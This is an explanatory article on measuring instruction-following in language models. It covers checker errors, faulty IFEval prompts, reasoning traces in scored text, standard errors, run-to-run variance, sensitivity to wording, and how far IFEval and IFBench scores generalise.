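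These results don't necessarily conflict. Zeng and colleagues changed which constraints came first, while the others asked whether coming first helps on average. If coming early helps some types of constraint and hurts others, the average can stay flat. For a current model and a handful of constraints, order probably matters little, but putting the hardest constraint first has no downside.

### Constraints that compete

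Checking each rule separately doesn't show whether one rule made another harder to follow. If a summary of Raymond's life has 310 words and one comma, it fails the comma check. The model may have ignored the comma ban, or it may have been able to follow it only in a text shorter than 300 words. To find out, someone has to rerun the request with only the comma ban, as Harada and colleagues did with their line-length rule.

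Vasileva also looked for competition by checking whether pairs of constraints were negatively correlated, as they would be if responses that met one more often missed the other. Only one of the 601 pairs had a negative correlation, and it was tiny. Vasileva concluded that interference between pairs of constraints does not cause the collapse in whole-prompt rates.

Constraints may interfere with each other even when their failures are uncorrelated. Suppose a model meets rule A 99% of the time on its own, but only 20% of the time when rule B is also in the prompt, whether or not the response meets B. The correlation between meeting A and meeting B is then zero, even though adding B lowered A's pass rate by 79 points. Harada and colleagues report results much like this, with nearly independent failures and pass rates that fall as constraints accumulate. Correlations can rule out a simple trade-off,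 in which a model meets one rule by breaking another, but they can't rule out that adding a rule makes the others harder to follow.

When two constraints contradict each other, a model can't satisfy both. Vasileva wrote 444 impossible prompts to see which constraint models would give up. Some banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". Models included the required word in 73% of these cases and never followed the ban. Checking each constraint separately would record a pass and a fail, but wouldn't show that the prompt was impossible to satisfy.

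Following constraints can also make a response worse at the requested task. In IFScale, when o3 was given 500 keywords to include in a report, it wrote so little that about every third word had to be one of them. An LLM judge's coherence scores for its reports dropped markedly, a decline that the keyword checks could not detect.

### Constraints of unequal importance

Both pass rates treat all constraints as equally important. For example, a shop might ask for a product description in JSON, in fewer than 50 words, with the brand name exactly twice. One response misses only the JSON format, and another misses only the brand count. Each meets two of the three constraints and fails as a whole, so they score the same. But the shop's software cannot read the first, while the second would probably go online without anyone noticing.

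A weighted rate would separate them. With a weight wᵢ for each constraint and vᵢ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, it is:

weighted rate = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

If JSON has a weight of 8 and the other two constraints a weight of 1 each, the first response scores 20% and the second 90%. The weights are hard to choose because they depend on the user. Someone pasting the description into a printed catalogue has no use for JSON and might care most about the length.

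## When does the checker give the wrong verdict?

A constraint is called verifiable if a program can check it, but the program can still be wrong because its rule may not match what the prompt asked for. Like loose scoring, strict scoring therefore produces both false passes, where the response breaks the constraint, and false fails, where the response meets it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describe the two kinds with two probabilities. Let t be the share of constraints that a model really meets, f the probability that the checker passes a constraint the model broke, and g the probability that it fails one the model met. Then:

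measured pass rate = t × (1 − g) + (1 − t) × f

If a model meets 90% of constraints (t), and the checker wrongly fails 5% of the constraints it meets (g) and wrongly passes 2% of those it breaks (f), the test reports a pass rate of 85.7%. As t approaches 100%, there are fewer broken constraints to pass by mistake, so false passes stop mattering and the score approaches its maximum of 1 − g, which is 95% in this example.

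### IFEval's faulty prompts

Some errors come from the test's own prompts and settings. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed IFEval by hand, using reports from other users, and sorted the flaws into four classes. They call the number of flawed cases small, but their list of revised prompts has 49 entries, or 9% of the test.

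| Flaw | Prompts revised | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The checker tests something other than what the prompt says | 37 | The prompt asks for "at least 5" sections, and the checker requires exactly five |
| The settings contradict the prompt | 5 | The prompt wants the letter "o" at least six times, and the setting is "less than 6" |
| Typing error in the prompt | 1 | The prompt asks for six asterisks and shows seven |
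| The constraints exclude each other | 6 | The model must repeat a text that contains commas and use no commas |

Most of the first class is probably harmless. In 29 of the 37 prompts, the model must write only in capitals or only in lowercase, and the checker also requires the response to be in English, which the prompt doesn't mention. A model given an English prompt will nearly always answer in English. Four more prompts ask for two of something, such as jokes, without saying that the two must differ.

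One flaw of this kind was in the code. A prompt for a tweet required at least four hashtags, so the checker had to count the "#" character, but the letter-counting function accepted only the letters a to z. Dong and colleagues extended it to accept all characters. In the listed cases they changed the prompt instead, even where the prompt made more sense than the check. The prompt about the letter "o" now asks for it to appear fewer than six times.

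The contradictory prompts are more serious, because a model that follows the instructions will fail them. In one, the model must begin by repeating the request word for word, then write a plot about two people who swap fingerprints, all without using commas. The request itself contains commas, so no response can pass under strict scoring. A response can pass under loose scoring if the repeated request takes up its first line, because the repetition check passes on the original text and the comma check passes once the script has deleted that line.

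Dong and colleagues also built an automatic screen to catch faulty prompts in the reworded versions of IFEval they were writing. They gave a language model the prompt, the settings and the checker's source code, and asked it whether the three agreed. The screen caught 898 of 900 prompts with planted errors, but they had tuned it on those same prompts. They also preferred false alarms to missed errors, so a person may still have to review what it flags.

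### Words, sentences and paragraphs

Other errors come from ordinary words that have no exact definition. IFEval itself uses two definitions of "paragraph". In one constraint type, paragraphs are separated by dividers of three asterisks, and in another by blank lines. The prompts usually include the definition, but a user who asks for four paragraphs rarely gives one.

*CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test with 59 constraint types, publishes its definitions. It counts words by removing punctuation and splitting at spaces, and it ends a sentence at every closing punctuation mark. Taken literally, that rule puts a sentence boundary inside "Dr. Silva", whereas Google's sentence counter has special handling for abbreviations. The same text can therefore have nine sentences in one test and ten in the other. A ban on "numbers" is also ambiguous, because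 it may or may not cover the word "three".

These definitions are harder to apply in other languages. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) extended IFEval to French, Spanish and Japanese in *M-IFEval*, with a native speaker in charge of each language. For Japanese, they dropped the word-count constraint because Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, and the constraints on capitals because it has none. They also wrote checkers for constraints that don't apply to English, such as a ban on katakana (one of the Japanese scripts) or a required number of "ñ" characters in Spanish. The French constraint on numbers bans Arabic numerals, so numbers written as words, such as "trois", are allowed.

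The ten constraint types with the lowest scores were each specific to one language. Across eight models, the average score was 14.3% for the katakana ban and 0.0% for the "ñ" count. Dussolle and colleagues print examples of such failures, so the models seem to have trouble, but a checker that rejected every response would also give a score of zero. Researchers should check results like this by hand before drawing conclusions about the models.

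*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapted IFEval to 30 languages, which meant changing the checkers as well as the prompts. Chinese, for example, has its own comma character, so a program that enforces a no-comma rule by searching for the English comma would pass a Chinese text full of commas. A prompt that requires "sneaker" ten times needs a translated keyword that matches the word a speaker would use, and the translators often had to correct such keywords by hand. The paper also mistakenly lists Greek as a script to which capitalization doesn't apply, although Greek has capital letters.

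Machine translation alone gives lower scores than this kind of adaptation. *Marco-Bench-MIF* reports a difference of 7% to 22% in its abstract, but the difference was minimal in Arabic and Chinese. It was larger in Yoruba, where the average whole-prompt rate was 22.1% with adapted prompts and 19.8% with machine-translated ones. Some of that gap may come from models misunderstanding the prompts rather than from wrong verdicts.

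### What the checker receives

A correct checker still gives a wrong verdict if it receives the wrong text. This can easily happen with reasoning models, which write a long train of thought, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Users normally don't count the trace as part of the response. If the checker does, a trace containing "no commas, at least 300 words, three highlights" breaks the comma ban even if the answer has no commas. An answer that is too short can also pass, because the trace's words count towards the 300.

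Some surprisingly low scores may come from leaving the model's reasoning trace in the scored text. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with EvoLM, a method in which one model alternates between answering prompts and writing the criteria for grading the answers. The trained model scored 38.6 on IFEval after 500 training steps and 38.8 after 1,000, but above 95 on a test of school mathematics. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, removed the trace before scoring, and the ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 73.75% with reasoning on and 75.05% with it off. Across five Qwen3 models, reasoning lowered the whole-prompt rate by only 0.55 to 3.52 points, so reasoning itself can't account for a gap of about 35 points. The EvoLM training or another difference in the set-up could also be responsible.

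Evaluation software can now remove reasoning traces, but only if the evaluator turns the option on. EleutherAI's widely used testing program, lm-eval, added the option in July 2025, well after the first reasoning models appeared, according to the release notes in *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). Older scores from that program may include the trace unless the evaluator removed it another way.

A limit on output length causes a related problem. NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces*, a guide to its evaluation software, sets the limit in its example at 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) and notes that this must cover both the reasoning and the final answer. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, there is no final answer to check. If it reaches the limit partway through the answer, the end is missing, including any postscript, required closing phrase or final bracket of a JSON object.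 A shortened answer is also more likely to meet an instruction to stay under a certain length.

A missing chat template can also lower a model's score. The template is the fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message begins and ends, and models trained for conversation expect it. Without it, a model may continue the prompt instead of answering it. In Hugging Face's *Question*, a thread about the company's public leaderboard, a user asked why one model appeared twice, with IFEval scores of about 41 and 75. The two entries also used different number formats, and another user suspected a related bug, but a member of the leaderboard's staff confirmed that the low score came from a run without the template. The model's other scores matched, so IFEval seems to have been unusually sensitive to the omission. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls* lists a missing template among the first things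 to check when a conversational model does worse than expected.

Sometimes nobody finds the cause of an unexpectedly low score. Jamesunnc reported a score of 55 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B in *Ifeval score 55 on inst-level loose-accuracy*, against 83.9 in the developer's report. The same script had given 90 for Llama 3.1 70B, which doesn't produce a reasoning trace. A trace in the scored text or a short output limit could explain the gap, but neither is confirmed in the post.

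Google's script also circulates in several versions. Inspect Evals runs a modified copy, and *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) took its IFEval scores from a separate code repository. A fix in one version, such as the extended "#" counter, doesn't automatically reach the others. It is unclear how much this changes IFEval scores, but small differences in code can have large effects. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of mathematics checkers in which two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of correct answers.

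### Which way the errors go

A rule that is narrower than the constraint rejects good responses that take an unexpected form, while a rule that is wider accepts bad responses that happen to have the feature it checks for. Gupta and Joshi find the same division in their survey. Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On one set of mathematics problems, such a checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. Rules that test a stand-in for the real requirement tend to accept too many responses.

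*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested increasingly strict checkers on 500 incorrect tool calls, which are JSON requests that a model sends to other software. A checker that looked only for the right field names passed 437 of them. Adding a check on the tool's name reduced this to 374, and also checking the field values reduced it to 187. Further checks for surplus fields and duplicates left 62, and only an exact comparison rejected all 500.

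IFEval-style constraint checkers can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a response, but the best direct evidence suggests that wrong fails are more common. Bonás and colleagues had a person judge 100 cases without seeing their checkers' verdicts. The person agreed with all 53 passes but overturned 8 of the 47 fails, so about one recorded failure in six was wrong. In five of the eight, the prompt asked only for bullet points, but the checker required a minimum number that the prompt didn't state. In two others, the checker counted the Portuguese "nos", which can mean "in the", as a first-person pronoun. In the last, the checker's list of connecting words was incomplete.

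Bonás and colleagues conclude that their scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. That is plausible, but 53 correct passes aren't enough to rule out that one pass in 20 is false. The audit also covers only one test, whose checkers are stricter in some respects than Google's.

In some cases, whether the verdict is wrong is a matter of taste. When a response had to start with the word "Observando", Claude Haiku 4.5 put a heading first, so the response began with the "#" that marks headings in Markdown. This happened on 13 prompts. The heading in the printed example starts with "Observando", so a reader who sees it on a formatted page would say that the model complied. The checker reads the raw text and marks the response as a failure.

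### Scores near the ceiling

These errors mattered less when GPT-4 failed almost a quarter of IFEval's prompts. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5's pass rate at 95.9%, or about 22 failures. In the original version of the test, the checker's settings contradict five prompts, and six more prompts contain incompatible constraints. If all eleven are as bad as the printed examples, even a model that follows every instruction it can would pass only about 98% of prompts under strict scoring. These eleven prompts could account for half of the remaining failures of a model at GPT-5's level.

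A model can score higher than that only if it passes some prompts by violating their instructions. For example, a template with fewer than six "o"s breaks the original prompt but passes the check. At this level, a further gain may only mean that the model's usual output happens to satisfy the checker.

Faulty prompts that no model can pass lower every score by about the same amount, so they don't change the ranking. Errors that depend on style can change it, because they lower some models' scores more than others'. For example, a model that often uses headings loses points on first-word constraints. In CAPITU, GPT-5.2 with reasoning scores 98.5% and GPT-5 scores 98.0%, a difference of one prompt in 200. Bonás and colleagues expect that fixing their checkers would raise most models' scores by one to two points, so we can conclude very little from the order of the top two.

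### Checkers written on demand

Hand-written checkers also cover only the constraints that somebody thought of in advance. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, try to remove this limit with a system called NSVIF, which builds its checkers after it receives the prompt:

1. A language model lists the constraints in the prompt and writes down how they combine, for example "A and either B or C".
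2. It sorts them into those that code can check, such as a word count, and those that depend on meaning, such as tone.
3. It writes a short program for each constraint of the first kind, and a question for an LLM judge for each of the second.
4. A logic solver, a program that works out whether a formula holds, combines the results into one verdict.

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 responses with known verdicts: 391 met all their constraints and 429 did not. With GPT-4.1 as its language model, NSVIF made 23 false passes and 18 false fails. GPT-4.1 as a simple judge made 2 false fails but 347 false passes, approving about four in five of the responses that should have failed. A version of NSVIF that kept the logic solver but used the language model to check every constraint made 81 false passes and 49 false fails. Much of the gain therefore comes from using code to count.

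All 23 of NSVIF's false passes occurred because GPT-4.1 changed the response while copying it into the checker, and the altered text met the constraints. Passing the original text directly to the program would presumably prevent this. Of the false fails, 12 were wrong judgments about meaning, and four occurred when the system failed to produce working code and fell back on the judge. With the much weaker GPT-4o mini, NSVIF did worse than a simple judge. That model often misjudged which constraints code could check, and it tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

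The test covers only English writing tasks and ten constraint types. The models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but an error rate of 5% is too high for ranking models that all score above 95%. A fixed set of checkers that people have audited and repaired still works better for that. NSVIF is more useful for prompts that have no checker, such as the instructions one program sends to a model in the middle of a longer task.

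## How stable is a pass rate across samples, runs and rewordings?

Even if every checker were correct, a model's pass rate would depend partly on chance. The score would change somewhat with a different set of 541 prompts, a second run on the same prompts, or a rewording of the same constraints. Near the top of the scale, any of these changes can move a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

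### Sampling error on 541 prompts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The score is then an estimate of the pass rate on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two. For a pass rate p on n prompts, it is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 95% of IFEval's 541 prompts, the standard error of its pass rate is 0.94 percentage points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side, or 95% ± 1.8 points, should contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues didn't draw their prompts at random from real use, so the interval applies only to other prompts built in the same way.

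If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For scores of 94% and 96%, this standard error is 1.32 points, so the 2-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

Results for a single constraint type are much less certain. IFEval's 834 constraints fall into 25 types, or about 33 cases per type, and at a pass rate of 90% the 95% interval is about ±10 points. The standard error formula also becomes unreliable with so few cases. A model that passes all 33 gets a standard error of zero, as if its true rate were known to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets and found that even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only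 92.5% of the time.

The Wilson interval is a recommended alternative to the usual formula for confidence intervals, and it never extends past 0% or 100%. For 30 passes out of 33, the usual formula gives 81% to 101%, while the Wilson interval gives 76% to 97%. For 33 out of 33, the Wilson interval is 90% to 100%. With samples this small, a table of pass rates by constraint type can reveal a serious weakness, but a difference of five points between two types means very little.

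### Comparing two models on the same prompts

The two models in the 94% and 96% comparison answered the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The calculation ignored this and treated their results as independent. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models' results on each prompt and computing the standard error of those differences. Prompts that both models pass or both fail then contribute a difference of zero, so only prompts where the models disagree add noise.

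Suppose one model fails 33 of the 541 prompts and another fails 22, which gives scores of 93.9% and 95.9%. How convincing the gap is depends on how many failures they share:

| Prompts both models fail | Only the weaker model fails | Only the stronger model fails | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 21 | 1.34 points | 1.5 |
| 10 | 23 | 12 | 1.09 points | 1.9 |
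| 18 | 15 | 4 | 0.80 points | 2.5 |

The first row is roughly what chance overlap would produce, and it matches the unpaired result. In the last row, the same two scores are good evidence that the second model is better. A reader with only the published percentages can't tell which row applies, so developers have good reason to publish results for each prompt.

Readers without that data can use a rule of thumb. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. If this holds for IFEval, a 2-point gap between models scoring around 95% is just over two standard errors, and a 1-point gap could easily be chance.

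### Several constraints in one prompt

Constraints in the same prompt share a response and can fail together, so three verdicts on one response carry less information than three verdicts on separate responses. For a per-constraint pass rate of 95%, the formula with n = 834 gives a standard error of 0.75 points, which may be too low because it treats every verdict as independent.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of verdicts in the same group. IFEval has 350 such pairs. If every pair had the same correlation ρ, the result would be:

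SE² = p × (1 − p) / 834 × (1 + 0.84ρ)

If the correlation between constraints (ρ) is 0.07, the average Vasileva found, the standard error rises only from 0.75 to 0.78 points. Perfect correlation would raise it only to 1.02, because most IFEval prompts have a single constraint. The correction matters more when prompts have many constraints. With twelve per prompt, a correlation of 0.07 would make the standard error a third larger. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

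Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, follows this approach. It uses the simple formula for the whole-prompt rates, which have one verdict per prompt, and clusters the per-constraint rates by prompt. It also clusters the error of its headline score, the average of the four rates, by prompt, because all four rates come from the same 541 responses. Averaging them therefore doesn't reduce the error the way averaging four separate runs would.

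Dong and colleagues report only the strict whole-prompt rate, following the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, so their scores aren't comparable with Inspect's average.

### Running the same test again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a pass rate can change from run to run. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, describes running each test three times with the same prompts and settings but a different random seed. On an Arabic version of IFEval, the standard deviation between runs was 0.9 points, so two runs of the same model could easily differ by a point. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this spread.

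Scores on agent tests can vary more. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, and that the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

The variation between runs is already part of the standard error for a single run. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from which prompts are in the test and one from the randomness of the answers:

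variance of the score = (variance between prompts + average variance of answers to the same prompt) / n

Adding 0.9 points for reruns to the 0.94 points from the formula would therefore be wrong. According to Wang, a more common mistake is to report only the spread between runs, which ignores the choice of prompts.

Averaging several runs reduces the variance from randomness in the model's answers but not the variance from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two runs cuts the total variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. These fractions will be different for a strong model, which passes most IFEval prompts nearly every time.

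Averaging helps most when combined with paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired test can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the randomness. At that setting, a prompt that the model would pass 60% of the time can become one it always passes, and a prompt it would pass 40% of the time can become one it always fails. The score then no longer varies between runs, but it depends more heavily on which prompts are in the test. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between questions tripled.

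### Small changes to the prompt

Dong and colleagues asked whether a model that passes a prompt also passes close variants of it. In a pilot, they turned 48 IFEval prompts with a length constraint into templates. They filled each template with every combination of 76 lengths, from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, and three relations ("at least", "at most" and "around"), which made 10,944 prompts.

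The pass rate of the small model Qwen3-8B fluctuated sharply as the requested length changed, most of all when the prompt used "around". The larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable. Even changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail.

That last result looks odd because any response that meets the 600-word limit also meets the 610-word limit. The new number must have led the model to write a different text, which sometimes ran too long. A second run of the same prompt at a normal temperature would also produce a different text, so the pilot doesn't separate sensitivity to the number from ordinary variation between answers. Each pass rate on the curve also comes from only 48 prompts, so swings of several percentage points are normal.

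The main test, IFEval++, covers all 541 prompts, after repairs to the faulty ones. Each has nine altered versions, three of each kind. For a prompt that asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep, the changes look like this:

- a rephrasing asks for a "blog-style article" on the same subject, still with at least 400 words;
- a distractor adds a further requirement, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs, which the checker ignores;
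- a reconfiguration changes the constraint, for example to around 450 words, and the checker's settings change with it.

Reliable@10 counts a group of ten prompts, the original and its nine versions, as passed only if the model passes all ten under strict whole-prompt scoring. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, which by default always chose the most likely next word.

GPT-5 had the best result, but its pass rate fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% when it had to pass all ten versions of a prompt, a measure called reliable@10. It failed 22 of the original prompts, and it passed another 95 but failed at least one altered version of each. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%, and Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. The ranking of the models also changed, with Gemma 3 27B moving from 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts to seventh on reliable@10.

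The drop also depends heavily on the constraint. The average pass rate across six strong models fell from 99.1% to 96.0% for titles and from 79.7% to 38.7% for responses entirely in capitals. For word counts, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 96% to 88% and Qwen3-32B's from 83.1% to 40.0%.

A system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, can also affect the score. Some system prompts that gave the model a persona lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. One that told the model to follow instructions better did not help.

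### What an all-ten score means

A score that requires ten passes can't be higher than a score that requires one of them, so some drop is certain whatever the cause. We can compare the drop with what chance alone would produce. If GPT-5 passed each version independently with a probability of 95.9%, it would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%, of groups. It actually passes all ten in 78.4% of groups, so its failures must cluster on a minority of prompts.

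Dong and colleagues also ran four models ten times on the unchanged prompts, at a temperature of 1, and counted the prompts that passed every time. The third column below shows the result of applying the independence formula to the single-run score.

| Model | Original prompt, once | All ten, if independent | Same prompt, all ten runs | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 4.3% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
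| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 26.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 43.9% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, repetition accounts for a drop of 6.5 points, and the altered versions for a further 14.6. The split is approximate because the repeats used random sampling and the altered versions did not. Still, the gap is at least 12 points for all four models, so the changes to the prompts clearly affect the results.

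It is less clear that wording is the reason, because some of the altered prompts are probably harder than the originals. "Around 450 words" allows a narrower range of lengths than "at least 400 words". A distractor gives the model one more thing to do, and Harada and colleagues had already found that added constraints lower the pass rate of the existing ones. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since rephrasing had the smallest effect. The model passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of groups, a drop of 5.5 points, compared with 88.7% for the reconfigurations and 86.5% for the distractors.

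Rephrasing also seems to have little effect on the average score. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) describes a test of 200 IFEval prompts with three paraphrases each, in which the main model's accuracy on the paraphrases was 1.01 times its accuracy on the originals. The average can stay level while individual verdicts change, because prompts that go from fail to pass can offset those that go from pass to fail. An all-ten score counts only the changes from pass to fail.

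The same property makes reliable@10 sensitive to faulty prompts. If just 1% of the altered versions were impossible to pass, scattered at random, about 9% of the groups would be impossible too. Dong and colleagues used their automatic screen to prevent this, and it caught 2,997 of a second set of 3,000 prompts with planted errors. They also argue that GPT-5's score shows that most groups are valid. It does, but a fair number of the 21.6% that GPT-5 failed could still be faulty. Natural errors may also be harder to detect than planted ones.

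Many of the failures were due to chance, at least for smaller models. Scores rose steeply when Dong and colleagues let a model answer each version several times and counted the version as passed if any answer passed. With three attempts per version, Qwen3-4B scored higher than the 71.0% that Llama 3.3 70B had reached with one. Qwen3-4B could evidently write a compliant response to most of the prompts but did not do so every time. A developer who can run a checker on the output could likewise generate several answers and use one that passes.

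The ten versions of a prompt in IFEval++ tend to pass or fail together, so its 5,410 prompts are not independent. The standard error is therefore calculated over groups of versions, which gives GPT-5's 78.4% an interval of about ±3.5 points, twice as wide as the interval around 95%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases the same way, by resampling whole questions. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

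The score that matters depends on who writes the prompts. A company that sends the same tested template thousands of times needs to know how often that exact wording works, which repeated runs will show. The operator of a public chatbot can't choose the users' wording and has more reason to care about variants. But few users would send all ten versions of a request, so even for the operator, 78.4% is not the share of requests that succeed.

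### When only the wording changes

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, isolated the effect of wording more strictly. They wrote 100 short tasks, each with an exact answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and phrased the length constraint in different ways. The task, the number and the checker stayed the same. They ran every combination three times on 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These are averages for 11 of them, since problems with the saved output ruled out the two Gemini models:

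| Wording of the constraint | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

The last row comes from a second panel, in which the plain wording scored 49.2%, so the baseline itself was stable.

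Negative wording can't be the whole explanation, because the double negative in the second row didn't lower the pass rate. A positive sentence that gave the number only at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") also lowered the pass rate, from 54.9% to 36.7% for the nine models in that comparison. With a looser target of 8 to 12 words, the gap was much smaller: the plain wording scored 89.4% and the "avoid" wording 80.6%. In a test of strict JSON output, the "avoid" wording scored higher than the plain one, at 20.6% against 13.1%.

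Misleading rewordings aren't the main cause of the lower scores either. Five people judged what each wording required, and all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" meant exactly N. The models still scored 12.2 points lower with it than with the plain wording.

These effects are probably larger than those a user would see on IFEval, because some of the wordings are unnatural and the exact counts were hard enough that even the plain wording failed half the time. GPT-5.5 also ran with reasoning switched off, and Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning usually made models more consistent across versions of a prompt. Zhou and colleagues rephrased IFEval's prompts so that a constraint type doesn't depend on a single sentence, which makes its pass rates a little less sensitive to wording.

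Wording can still change which model ranks first. With the plain instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first. With "Use no word count except N", it fell to fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Of the pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places. Some of those swaps would have happened by chance between models with similar scores, but the 95% interval runs from 17.0% to 36.4%. If a test words each constraint in only one way, a narrow lead may depend on that wording.

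## Do high scores carry over to constraints and settings the test did not include?

IFEval has been public since 2023, and a developer can train a model on all 25 of its constraint types. A high score could therefore mean that the model follows exact constraints in general, or only that it has learned these 25. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to find out which.

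### How IFBench differs from IFEval

IFBench has 58 constraint types that are not among IFEval's 25. They fall into seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy. One type requires two statements for every question, one requires a French word at every Nth position, and one requires at least ten palindromes of five or more letters. Pyatkin and colleagues collected some of the constraints by asking people outside the team what they had tried with language models, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those that a Python function could check and deliberately included hard ones.

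IFBench's requests come from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each request has one or two constraints attached. Annotators checked that the constraints suited the request, since a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. Strict and loose scoring work much as in IFEval. IFBench also has a multi-turn version, in which the model is given a request and a finished reply and must rewrite the reply to meet a constraint.

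The paper reports 300 prompts in the test, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*, which shows results for each prompt, lists 294. The six missing prompts are 2% of the test, so they can change a score by about two points at most.

IFBench's checkers can be wrong too. One prompt on the Stanford page asks for quotations nested three deep, but the response counts as correct with only two levels. The checker may have mistaken the apostrophe in "one's" for a quotation mark.

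### Scores in 2025 and 2026

When IFBench came out, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. On IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%, though OpenAI's o3 scored higher. The gap was widest for small models. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

Scores have since risen a lot. In late November 2026, the top results on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* were 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3. With about 300 prompts, a single run at that level has a 95% interval of roughly ±4 points, so the three are effectively tied. None of them is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, possibly because Artificial Analysis had not tested those companies' newest models.

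The gap between the two tests has narrowed but not closed. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, scores 95.0% on IFEval according to LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. The site's *IFBench* page lists it at 76.5%. These figures need some caution because the site also ranks an older model, Hermes 3 70B, first on IFBench with 81.2%, well ahead of much newer models, which is probably a mistake.

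High IFBench scores are also harder to interpret now. In 2025 the benchmark's constraint types were new to every model. They have since been public for more than a year, and developers who report IFBench scores have a clear reason to train on similar constraints. Some of the rise in scores is surely real improvement, but IFBench can no longer show how a model handles constraints its developers have never seen.

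### Training on some constraints, testing on others

Pyatkin and colleagues also measured how much training on one set of constraints improves performance on another. They wrote 29 more constraint types, called IFTrain, separate from IFBench's 58. They added constraints from IFTrain and IFEval to ordinary requests, which gave them 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts in most experiments. They then trained models by reinforcement learning, using the checkers to set the reward.

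Starting from an intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B, the training raised the IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and the IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures because it compares against the finished Tülu model.) The IFEval gain is weak evidence of generalisation because the model had practised those constraint types. The IFBench gain is better evidence, and at 19.1 points it is substantial. Still, training eliminated about 59% of the model's failures on IFEval and only 26% of those on IFBench. The IFBench gain also varied by category. The pass rate for "words" constraints rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, but the rate for "count" constraints rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

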